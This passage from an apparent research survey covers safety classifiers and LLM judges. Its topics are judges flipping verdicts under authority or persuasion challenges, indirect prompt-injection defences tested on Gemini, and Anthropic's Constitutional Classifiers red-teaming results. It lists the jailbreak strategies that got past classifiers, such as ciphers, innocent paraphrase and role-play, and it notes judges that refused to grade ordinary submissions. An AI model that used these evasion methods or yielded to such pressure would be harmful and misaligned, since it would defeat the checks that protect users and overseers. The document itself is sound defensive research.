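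On WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreak prompts and harmless lookalikes, the version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix missed 3.85% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 7.62% of the harmless ones. An earlier guard model, AprielGuard, caught almost the same share of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless ones. ARBITER also wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. These are strong results for a classifier of this size. However, many of the same researchers created both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so the test may differ less from the training data than Islam and colleagues claim.

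With its extra reasoning, ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor, about ten times as long as a version without reasoning. Two annotators checked 200 examples and found that ARBITER's comparison of the two readings agreed with its final label in only about 85% of them. A judge that reasons in text also gives attackers something further to influence. Wang and colleagues similarly say that guardrails that explain themselves may open new routes for attack.

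Islam and colleagues break down their results by type of harm, such as fraud or hate speech, but not by type of framing. A low average miss rate can therefore hide a high one for a particular framing. For example, if one in ten of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts relied on persuasion, ARBITER could miss 30% of those and fewer than 1% of the others and still have the reported miss rate.

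## Experiments on general-purpose models asked to judge harm

A general-purpose model prompted to judge harm runs in a separate call, but it keeps the chat model's training to follow instructions, agree with people and decline unpleasant tasks. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such judges often reversed a verdict when someone challenged it, and some missed attacks in the text they were reading. The judges also mostly ignored developers' instructions to apply an unusual definition of harm. A possible explanation is that a judge can be swayed only on questions its training didn't settle.

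### The task and the evidence in one prompt

A prompted judge receives its task and the suspect text as one sequence of tokens, and only training and formatting indicate which instructions to follow. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that current models do not perfectly distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data.

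Embedded instructions exploit this weakness directly. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025), a study of commands hidden in multiple-choice questions, attributes the danger to the mechanism that also lets a model follow legitimate instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that text planted in a judged answer can sway the verdict and can also work on judges it wasn't developed on.

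A text can state that experts have already reviewed and cleared it, without giving the model any command. A model that raters rewarded for agreeing with informed people may accept that claim.

A judge may also answer the request it is supposed to assess, as some models tested by Zhao and colleagues and by Young did. Or it may refuse to assess the request. *GuardVal* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B sometimes declined to give feedback on jailbreak attempts when it served as the evaluator.

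In both cases the software gets no label. The texts that a judge refuses to label are presumably the most alarming, so letting them through is especially risky, but blocking them also stops harmless texts that only sound alarming.

### Challenging a verdict after the fact

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested how easily further conversation changes a model's verdict. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 pairs of chatbot answers to ordinary questions and asked which answer in each pair was better. They then challenged the verdict in one of three ways. A doubt challenge questioned the verdict without adding anything new, an authority challenge said that outside experts disagreed, and an evidence challenge gave reasons for preferring a particular answer.

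Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When the challenge argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed, and the authority challenge alone changed 74%.

Challenging the judges was a poor way to identify wrong verdicts. They changed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with human preferences, but also 45% of those that agreed. Because most of the original verdicts were correct, 64% of the changes were to verdicts that had been correct. The judges reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in every case, so an operator could not have used low confidence to find the verdicts that would change. When a judge reversed a verdict, its new explanation shared little wording with the old one.

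In this test, the challenge always favoured the rejected answer, so a judge that moved towards the challenger's choice would look the same as one that simply abandoned its own. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a control in which they picked the favoured answer without regard to the verdict. In about half of these cases, the challenge supported what the judge had already said. They measured steering as

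P(final verdict = favoured answer) − P(verdict after a neutral prompt = favoured answer)

The result was −0.018, so the challenges did not steer the judges towards the favoured answer. They still changed 19.4% of verdicts, and the authority challenge changed 31.7%.

If the neutral verdicts matched the original ones, as they did in the main test, these figures imply that the judges reversed about 18% of verdicts when the challenge opposed them and about 21% when it agreed with them. This is odd, because an argument for one answer should not push a judge towards the other. The follow-up probably made the judges act as if their verdicts had been mistakes, whichever answer the challenger named. Dutta and Moharir do not explain why opposing challenges changed 49% of verdicts in the main test but only about 18% in the control. The lower figure is probably safer to rely on.

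The difference between reversing and steering matters less for a harm judge because there are only two labels and an attacker would challenge only verdicts of "harmful", so every reversal would help the attacker. But most guarded systems don't let the user argue with the judge, and the software just acts on the label. The weakness matters where users can contest a verdict or the judge keeps earlier exchanges in its context. A developer can avoid much of it by having the judge reach each verdict in a new context.

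The experiment measured preferences between answers, not harm. Preferences are often close calls, and the closest calls produced the least stable verdicts. When the two judges had initially disagreed, 75% of verdicts changed, compared with 43% when they had agreed. Verdicts on flagrantly harmful text might therefore be much harder to change by argument than these averages suggest.

### Eleven ways to persuade a referee

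An attacker who cannot reply to the judge can still put persuasion in the text it judges. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an automated version of a fantasy role-playing game. One model runs the story, and a second model, the judge, decides whether each action a player describes is allowed. The judge sees the player's text, the room and the state of the game, so its job resembles that of a harm judge applying house rules.

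The researchers wrote forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from too far away, and supported them with eleven kinds of persuasion. Some were emotional, such as begging, flattery, humour and urgency. Others claimed that the action was common, it hardly mattered, a rulebook permitted it or the judge had a duty to allow it. The rest added a reason within the story, reworded the action or tried to insert the judge's own output format. For each kind, they ran ten prompts 20 times on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini.

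The judges usually rejected the action, but some were much easier to persuade than others. Llama 3.3 was persuaded far more often than Gemma 2, which was the most resistant of the four models despite having about an eighth as many parameters as Llama 3.3. Size alone evidently does not determine how easily a model is persuaded, and a developer who picks a judge for its general ability may choose one that is easy to persuade.

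Two gaps in the design limit the conclusions the rates support. Berlaimont and colleagues report no rate for the same forbidden actions without persuasion, so some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes about the rules. The 200 verdicts for each kind of persuasion also come from only ten texts, each judged 20 times.

Six of the nine volunteers who played the game answered "yes" or "rather yes" when asked whether the judge's checks were easy to bypass, a less favorable view than the automated test would suggest. The volunteers may have found approaches that the researchers' list left out, since players can adjust their wording after each rejection.

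The study also shows how persuasion can overlap with relevant information. In one example, the player says the character is an experienced thief who can open simple locks without tools. This claim, like a user's claim to be a nurse, deserves some weight if it is true. A character sheet could confirm the thief's skills, but a harm judge usually has no comparable record of the user.

### Tests that use harm verdicts

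Neither experiment asked a model to classify harm, but others have. *Jagged Judges* (2026) applies pressure like Dutta and Moharir's to safety verdicts. The judge labels an assistant's reply as safe or unsafe, and a challenger then claims that a moderation expert with 15 years of experience, or three independent reviewers, reached the opposite verdict. This tests whether the judge defers to authority when judging safety, although the challenge still comes after the verdict.

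*Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding wrappers, or surrounding text, to a reply can flip safety judges' verdicts. The researchers use replies that either comply with a harmful request or refuse it, and they leave the replies themselves unedited. Because all of the harmful content remains, a changed verdict cannot be due to a change in the request, whereas it could be with the persuasive rewrites that Zhao and colleagues used.

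The researchers calculate the flip rate only from replies that the judge initially labelled correctly. They also have each judge they reach through an API score the original replies three times, to measure how often its verdict changes on identical text. They count a flip rate as an effect only if it clearly exceeds that background rate. Finally, they test whether verdicts move towards "safe" more often than towards "unsafe", because only a move towards "safe" helps an attacker.

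Even a simple wrapper, such as cautionary warnings, can lower a judge's harm rating. In an example from *RED QUEEN* (2024), a GPT-4o judge gave a response the lowest harm rating when it contained warnings and the highest after the researchers removed them, although this is only one case. Anyone who wants the information can skip the warnings.

### The judge's own instructions

Small changes to the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts that defined harm in the same way and used each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Half the prompts asked for a separate assessment of each claim in a response, and half asked for one overall assessment. Within each group, half gave the judge an expert persona. The judge labelled six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench.

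DeepSeek V3, one of the six models, judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of responses harmful, depending on the prompt. Rewording the prompt while keeping its structure and use of a persona the same changed this share by up to 20.1 percentage points. The expert persona made less difference than the exact wording.

Most of this instability came from copyright. Across the 12 prompts, the share of copyright responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 points. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the total, so this variation alone moved the overall rate by about 10 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all because the judge found no harmful responses there. It is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm, so it's not surprising that the instructions mattered most for copyright.

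Zhang's experiment means that an operator cannot assume two prompts with the same definition of harm have the same false negative rate. It doesn't show which prompt was best, because Zhang had no human labels for comparison. Zhang also left out the judge's outputs that had no readable verdict (about 4.6%), which an operator of a live system could not do.

### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

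A judge can also have the opposite problem and respond too little to its instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, ten of them general-purpose models and three fine-tuned for safety. They treat a verdict as the result of two steps, in which the judge first identifies a request's topic and severity and then applies a policy that maps each combination of the two to "safe" or "unsafe".

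To test the first step, they wrote 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to have learned in training. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Unrelated explanations did not noticeably reduce performance. On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models had already learned the terms. The models were also more likely to change a verdict when the words in a prompt were rare in a large collection of web text, so new information affected their verdicts mainly when they had learned little about the terms.

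In the second step, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the policy. One policy counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for support services. On the multilingual set, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts (roughly 39 of 779) when they should have changed more than 15% (at least 117).

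When the researchers removed the standard policy, the judges' accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, presumably because the policy closely matched what the models had learned in safety training. An operator who tests a judge only with a conventional policy might therefore wrongly conclude that the judge is following it.

The researchers also tried an absurd policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied it perfectly, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, misjudged 15% to 45% of the prompts that were harmful in the ordinary sense and therefore safe under this policy. Llama Guard and Nemotron, two of the safety-tuned judges, also did badly.

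Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2, and removing all mention of safety, more than doubled the judges' response to the changed policies, though the judges still did not apply them fully. This is good evidence that the words "safe" and "unsafe" trigger the definition learned in training, since the rules and prompts were otherwise the same.

### What rigidity gives and costs

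A judge with a fixed standard of harm should be harder to manipulate. If a developer's explicit instruction that self-harm content is acceptable hardly changes the verdict, the same claim in a user's message probably won't change it much either. This is an inference, because Alloula and colleagues did not test hostile framing, but they do warn that a more adaptable judge would also be more vulnerable to false or irrelevant information.

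However, rigidity protects only the second step. The judges accepted explanations of terms they didn't know, and these could come from an attacker as easily as from a developer. Falsely claiming that an unfamiliar code word means something innocent might therefore work better than claiming that a familiar kind of harm is permitted. The same reasoning suggests that framing will affect borderline requests most, because the judge's verdict on them isn't firm. Dutta and Moharir's close calls and Zhang's copyright cases both fit that pattern.

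Some operators have legitimate reasons to depart from a large AI company's usual rules. A newspaper may need to discuss violence in detail, and a service for children may need to block things that most adults would accept. Either could write a careful policy and still get verdicts based on the AI company's rules. The newspaper would then get more false positives and the children's service more false negatives, even when nobody is attacking the system.

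Alloula and colleagues found that neither responsiveness to context nor responsiveness to policy was associated with accuracy, so operators can't infer either from a benchmark score. They can check responsiveness to policy directly by reversing one rule in the policy and counting how many of the affected verdicts change.

### Judges trained to read a policy

Some developers train judges to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. The best-known example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes as a pair of open-weight reasoning models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that classify content according to a given policy. It falls between a trained classifier and a prompted judge because it is trained for a fixed task but gets its definition of harm from the prompt.

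Such a judge has to follow the policy it is given and ignore commands in the conversation it is judging. The usual format puts the two in different kinds of message. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policy-reading judges, gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy in the developer's message and the conversation in the user's message. *CourtGuard* (2026) uses the same arrangement. Separate messages show the model where a command came from more reliably than delimiters within a single message, which an attacker can imitate. But the model must also have learned to treat the user's message as evidence, and most chat training teaches it to treat that message as a request.

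*AdaGuard* (2026) instead has a reasoning judge check the text against each numbered policy independently. This should make it harder for a general impression of innocence to decide the whole verdict, although a false claim about what the text means could still affect every check. In the paper's tests with changing policies, reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, with the largest gains for cyberattacks and disinformation. Training therefore seems to improve how well a judge reads policies. However, a higher score could also come from a better general sense of harm, so these tests do not replace testing the judge with a reversed rule.

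### A judge that reads the attack

Shi and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of judges that face embedded instructions, although their judges look for attacks on an AI agent rather than harmful content. In their setting, a user asks Gemini to do an ordinary task, such as summarising recent emails. One of the emails contains a command from an attacker to send them the user's passport number. This is called indirect prompt injection because the command reaches the model through retrieved data.

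One defence, the retrieved data classifier, prompts a separate model to say whether the retrieved text contains a prompt injection, and compares the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". Shi and colleagues point out that this classifier reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can write commands aimed at it too. Another defence, the user instruction classifier, reads only the user's request and Gemini's response, not the retrieved data, and checks whether the response is a plausible way of carrying out the request.

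The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded despite the defence. The columns are three automated methods for finding effective attack texts. In each cell, the first figure is for texts developed against Gemini without the defence, and the second is for texts developed with the defence in place (adaptive attacks).

| Defence | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
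| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.8 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Retrieved data classifier | 68.2 / 5.0 | 0.4 / 14.8 | 37.6 / 10.8 |
| User instruction classifier | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 3.0 |
| Gemini judges its own response | 44.2 / 54.6 | 21.2 / 66.2 | 18.0 / 26.0 |
| Marking off the retrieved text | 18.0 / 82.4 | 13.0 / 64.8 | 75.2 / 82.2 |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8 / 8.4 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 10.8 |

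The adaptive figure is sometimes lower. This shouldn't happen if the attacker searches well, because the older texts are still available. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search program poor feedback without making the system safer. The higher figure in each cell is therefore the better guide to the risk.

On that reading, the retrieved data classifier let through up to 68.2% of attempts and the user instruction classifier at most 3.0%. This fits the concern about reading the attacker's text but doesn't prove it. The texts behind the 68.2% figure were written to control Gemini, not the classifier, so the classifier may simply have failed to recognise them. The two classifiers also had different tasks, and a response that emails a passport number when the user wanted a summary is easy to recognise as wrong.

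The retrieved data classifier also had a high false positive rate in earlier tests with Gemini 1.5, wrongly flagging 31.1% or 82.1% of harmless cases, depending on the version of Gemini. For this classifier, Shi and colleagues mostly used ShieldGemma with a new rule in its prompt. Their harmless emails were spam, which may resemble the content ShieldGemma was trained to flag, and it produced no false positives in a separate test on authentic emails. The new prompt had apparently not changed what the model was most likely to flag, as with the safety-tuned judges that Alloula and colleagues tested.

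Withholding the attacker's text helps against indirect prompt injection because the user is honest, so the judge can compare the response with a trusted request. This advantage does not carry over easily to jailbreaks, where the user wrote the attack and the request itself is suspect. Even in the email case, Shi and colleagues expect the defence to fail when the attacker's aim resembles the user's, for example when the user wants emails forwarded and the attack changes only the recipient.

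### The same model as generator and judge

Using the generator as its own judge is convenient, but one would expect it to miss attacks that have just worked on it. This can be checked directly for Gemini 1.5, because Shi and colleagues measured how often self-reflection (asking the same model whether an attack took place) caught attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Gemini 1.5 Flash missed 4.0%, 0.6% and 8.7% of the successful attacks from the three methods. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed none from two methods and 1.3% from the third. Flash wrongly flagged no harmless cases, and Pro wrongly flagged 2% of them. So a model can follow an embedded command and then recognise what happened in a new call. Similarly, the models in Meguimtsop and Acuna's study often recognised misconduct in requests they had not refused.

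The results for Gemini 2.0 are much less reassuring. Between 18.0% and 44.2% of attempts got past both calls to the same model, even though the attack texts were not developed against the judge. When they were, the range rose to 26.0% to 66.2%. These figures are for the most successful attack text each method found, so they are higher than an average would be, but an attacker would also use the most successful text.

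A separate model did not consistently do better than self-reflection. If we take the higher figure in each cell, the retrieved data classifier did worse against two of the attack methods and much better against Beam Search, which produces nearly random strings. The comparison is rough because the separate model was a repurposed safety classifier and may have been less able than Gemini. Still, it suggests that a judge's ability and the evidence it receives can matter as much as whether its weights differ from those of the model it judges.

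Self-reflection probably did well on Gemini 1.5 partly because the judge could see the response. Flash flagged 65% to 88% of all attack texts, compared with 91% to 99% of the successful ones, so successful attacks seem to have been easier to recognise than failed ones. A harmful answer to a jailbreak may be less obvious than a stolen passport number, especially if it is framed as fiction or analysis.

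### Marking off the text and limiting the output

The simplest defence against embedded instructions is to mark where the untrusted text begins and ends. Shi and colleagues tested a stronger version called spotlighting, which inserts a special token after every eight characters of the retrieved text and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. They applied it to the agent, not to a judge, but a prompted judge must also tell data from commands.

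On Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from 82–98% to at most 3%. On Gemini 2.0, between 64.8% and 82.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded despite spotlighting. Shi and colleagues found that the tokens spotlighting inserts worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack. The model had not learned a general rule about which text to trust, so attackers only needed commands that still worked when broken up.

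Instructions worked better when placed after the untrusted text than before it. In a test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a description of prompt injection placed before the email left the attack success rate at 98.2%, against 98.4% with no defence. The same description after the email lowered it to 63.4%, and one example of the correct behaviour lowered it to 19.8%. On Gemini 2.0, a warning after the email kept the success rate of every attack method at or below 10.8%, even when the attacks were adaptive. The warning was specific to this attack because it told the model not to reveal private information. For a harm judge, the equivalent would be to repeat the question and the policy after the suspect text, which takes very little extra computation.

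Placing instructions after the text can have side effects. In the Gemini 1.5 tests, putting descriptions and examples after the email lowered the quality of ordinary summaries from about 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.20 on an internal scale. Although this result is for summaries, the same emphasis on attacks could make a judge flag more harmless text, so an operator would need to measure the false positive rate again.

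Developers can also restrict the output to a label, for example by having the software compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as the retrieved data classifier did. This prevents a prompted judge from answering the request, refusing to judge, or producing unreadable outputs like those Zhang discarded. The probabilities also give the operator a score with an adjustable cut-off, which Shi and colleagues suggest using to control false positives.

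Restricting a judge to fixed labels doesn't stop the text from influencing its verdict. The retrieved data classifier had only two possible answers and still missed most of the attacks from one method. A judge that would have written a refusal must also now pick a label, and it won't necessarily pick "harmful". Since "no" can also begin a refusal, forcing a choice could turn a visible failure into a false negative. It is therefore safer to test the judge on texts it refuses to discuss before restricting it to labels.

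## Red teaming of models guarded by classifiers

In a guarded system, an attacker must get a harmful answer from the generator and get past the classifier in the same conversation. These aims can conflict, because a request vague enough to look harmless may produce an answer too vague to use, while a blunt request may produce a full answer that the classifier then blocks. Unlike experiments on fixed texts, red teaming the whole system captures both this difficulty and the attacker's main advantage, the ability to try something else after each failure.

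A successful attack shows that every layer failed on one conversation. When an attack fails, testers have to switch layers off and rerun the same prompts to find out which layer stopped it.

### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest early account of a model guarded by classifiers, a system Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The domain was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a novice would need reliable answers to many separate questions.

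Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A helpful-only model (one trained to help but not to refuse) writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model then filters out accidental refusals. This should keep the classifiers from learning to treat an apology as a sign that an answer is harmless, a shortcut that *When Refusal Looks Safe* found in other guard models.

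The researchers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, varying the system message, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each new example keeps the label of the original. For the first prototype, they also had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

To limit false positives, the constitution also lists harmless subjects close to the forbidden ones, such as school chemistry, and the training data includes ordinary requests written by contractors. Adding the examples generated from the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%. These examples help because a classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry needs a high cut-off to keep false positives down, which makes it miss more harmful content.

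The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier receives the request inside a template that describes the task, and classifies the request by predicting the next token. The researchers also trained it to block attempts to set up a code with the generator, because the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

The output classifier reads only the answer and gives a score after every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. Its training loss is

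λ × (next-token prediction loss) + Σ cross-entropy(y, pₜ)

where y is the label of the complete answer, pₜ is the estimated probability of harm after t tokens, and λ sets the weight of the first term. That term keeps the classifier good at predicting text, but the verdict comes from a separate output layer, so the term gives no reward for a "harmless" verdict. During training, pₜ gradually changes from the current score to the highest score so far. This matches how the system works, since it can't take back a decision to stop.

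Sharma and colleagues also tested how the choice of starting model affects a classifier. They trained classifiers on the same data from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: one with only pretraining, one trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one with further training to be only helpful. The pretrained version produced the best input and output classifiers. The researchers suspect that chat training had given the other two their own definitions of harm, which conflicted with the constitution, much as Alloula and colleagues found with prompted judges. They did not test that explanation, but the result supports building a classifier from a model without chat training.

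### The 3,000-hour exercise

For the prototype, Anthropic fine-tuned classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard the same model. It invited 405 people to attack the system in a bug bounty, and about 183 took an active part. Participants knew the system's architecture and tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that interval.

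A language model scored each answer by how much of the important detail from helpful-only answers it contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average helpful-only answer. For most of the program, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and then resubmit once.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as a helpful-only answer, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a software error had still let up to 128 more tokens through.

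Partial success matters less when a harmful project has many steps, as Sharma and colleagues illustrate with a simple model. Suppose that a project has 50 steps, and that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. With full answers throughout, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the attacker gets full answers to 60% of questions and half-detailed ones to the rest, the chance of completing each step is

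0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

and 0.77⁵⁰ is about two in a million. The researchers call this an illustration, and its assumptions are generous to the defence. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and repeat a failed step.

The larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a general chatbot. The exercise therefore shows how well a classifier works when its threshold for blocking is very low, but not how well it would work at a false positive rate that users would accept.

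### How much the classifiers contributed

The model guarded by the classifiers was also trained to refuse. Anthropic says in its summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that it trains Claude to refuse requests about producing chemical and biological weapons. Taken alone, the bounty result therefore reflects the classifiers and the refusal training together.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts through versions of the system with parts removed. With a helpful-only generator and no classifiers, about 16% of the prompts got a harmful answer. Safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier to the safety-trained generator reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

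On these prompts, the classifiers did nearly all of the blocking. The researchers don't report what share of prompts would get past the classifiers with a helpful-only generator. Safety training stopped only about 2% of the prompts, so even if the classifiers had missed all of those, the share getting through would be about 2.5%.

About 84% of the prompts failed even against a model with no safety training, probably because the red teamers had changed their questions so much to avoid the safeguards. Disguising a request lowers the quality of the answer, which a test of the classifier alone would not reveal. Disguise may also explain why safety training did so little here, since the generator is less likely to refuse a disguised request.

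These results don't show that the classifiers did better because they lack a helpfulness objective, since the classifiers were also trained on thousands of examples in known jailbreak styles, for one narrow kind of harm. A fair test would include the same examples in the generator's safety training.

### A version with fewer refusals

Anthropic next built smaller classifiers from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules that covered only chemical weapons. It used them to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested the system with about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The researchers had removed prompts that failed against a helpful-only model, so nearly all the remaining prompts would have worked without safeguards. Sonnet's own training blocked 14% of them, and the guarded system blocked over 95%, including on attacks that used techniques absent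 from the classifiers' training data.

By the same reasoning, the classifiers would have let through at most about 18% with a helpful-only generator. They also did better than a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as the judge, even when its prompt included 32 examples. The researchers chose the cut-offs partly to maximise detection on their jailbreak set, which probably inflates the result slightly. In about 1% of attempts, the output classifier flagged the answer only after the system had shown something harmful.

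These classifiers increased refusals and compute much less than the prototype did. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They increased compute by 23.7%. The effect on refusals was larger for chemistry. Among 1,000 chemistry-related conversations, the generator refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, the false positive rate was 26%.

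### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader immediately showed people whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge across more than 300,000 chats.

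No participant passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four later did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called a second participant's jailbreak borderline because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially change the prompt for some other questions.

Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and would have to test an answer by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain on what it found. But a real attacker has more than a week.

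The grader was itself a prompted judge, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Some researchers had seen the same failure in Llama 2, and Anthropic's proposed remedy includes using a helpful-only model. The errors changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions.

### Which strategies got through

Red teamers' strategies fall roughly into three groups according to what they exploit. The table compares the main strategies in the highest-scoring bounty reports with those that Anthropic lists as most successful in the public challenge. A dash means that the strategy is not on that list.

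| Strategy | What it exploits | Bounty | Public challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | Generator's readiness to help | – | Yes |
| Known jailbreak templates, series of examples | Generator's readiness to help or continue | – | – |
| Ciphers and encodings | Hidden content | – | Yes |
| Harmless paraphrase or substitute words | Hidden content | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a task into innocent parts | Hidden content | – | – |
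| Prompt injection | Judge or generator | – | Yes |
| Very long answers | Grading | Yes | – |

Bounty participants also escalated gradually over several turns and put text into images. It is hard to say whether gradual escalation targets the generator or the classifier, because it can both lead the generator into answering and keep the harmful aim out of any single message.

Disguising the harmful content was the most reliable approach. Replacing dangerous terms with vague or innocent ones appears on both lists. The output classifier also had difficulty with ciphers, as Wei and colleagues predicted for a classifier that is worse at interpreting text than the model it checks. Training the input classifier to block coded communication evidently did not fully solve this problem.

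The strongest reports in the bounty owed much of their success to the scoring method. A long answer full of general technical detail could earn points without explaining the forbidden process. Sharma and colleagues examined such answers by hand and concluded that many were much less useful than their scores suggested. The published examples support this conclusion, although a developer has an obvious interest in reaching it.

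None of the bounty's successful attacks used established jailbreaks that keep the harmful request in plain words, such as prompts that show the generator a long series of compliant answers. This could be because such prompts work through the generator's objectives and a trained classifier does not share them, or because the classifiers had seen many similar prompts in training.

Role-play did better in the public challenge, which seems to count against the view that removing helpfulness is enough. Every successful conversation had to pass the classifiers, so role-play did not get those attacks blocked, but it may not have affected the classifiers' decisions at all. An attacker could use a role to persuade the generator and a cipher to hide the answer, and Anthropic does not report how often people combined the two or which layer each strategy defeated. Running the same requests through the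 classifiers without the role would show whether it made a difference.

The same doubt applies to prompt injection, since a planted command could be addressed to the generator, the judge or both.

Attacks aimed at one layer can also give a misleading idea of how well the whole system resists attack. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline with prompted judges on clearly harmful requests. A persuasion attack that worked on an unguarded model succeeded on 0% of them, while an attack aimed at the pipeline succeeded on 71%.

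### What government testers and system cards report

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks commercial systems with the developers' cooperation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, its red team leader, Davies, says the team worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers and with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and found a number of attacks that the companies then worked to fix.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the effort required had grown. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on 98% of harmful biology requests. For another, released six months later, it took over seven hours to develop a new attack that worked on 89%. The institute links such progress to extra layers of defence, including classifiers,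 better safety training and faster repairs, but comparing two models cannot show how much each contributed.

Results from 2026 are mostly about cyberattacks, because developers now have to stop models from helping with those too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a universal jailbreak that the institute developed in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

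According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In February 2026, the institute had also announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

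OpenAI has responded partly by strengthening the generator. *Path to Astra* describes a combination of trained refusals, classifiers (including some that read activations) and later detection of abuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its system card, OpenAI also retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Safety training can apparently still improve a good deal, at least on a developer's own tests, so the weak contribution of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training in 2025 did not reflect a fixed limit on generators.

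Anthropic's results look better for classifiers. According to its June 2026 system card, when Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber use, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A false positive then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer, so the operator can set a lower cut-off. SecurityWeek reports that a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak of these classifiers, and that at least 95% of early sessions never triggered the weaker model.

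These reports show whether testers could beat a system, but they include little about the effect of framing. Developers and institutes keep the details of working attacks private, for good reason, so outsiders usually can't tell whether role-play or persuasion changed a classifier's verdict or the attacker hid the content from it.

### How much a failed search proves

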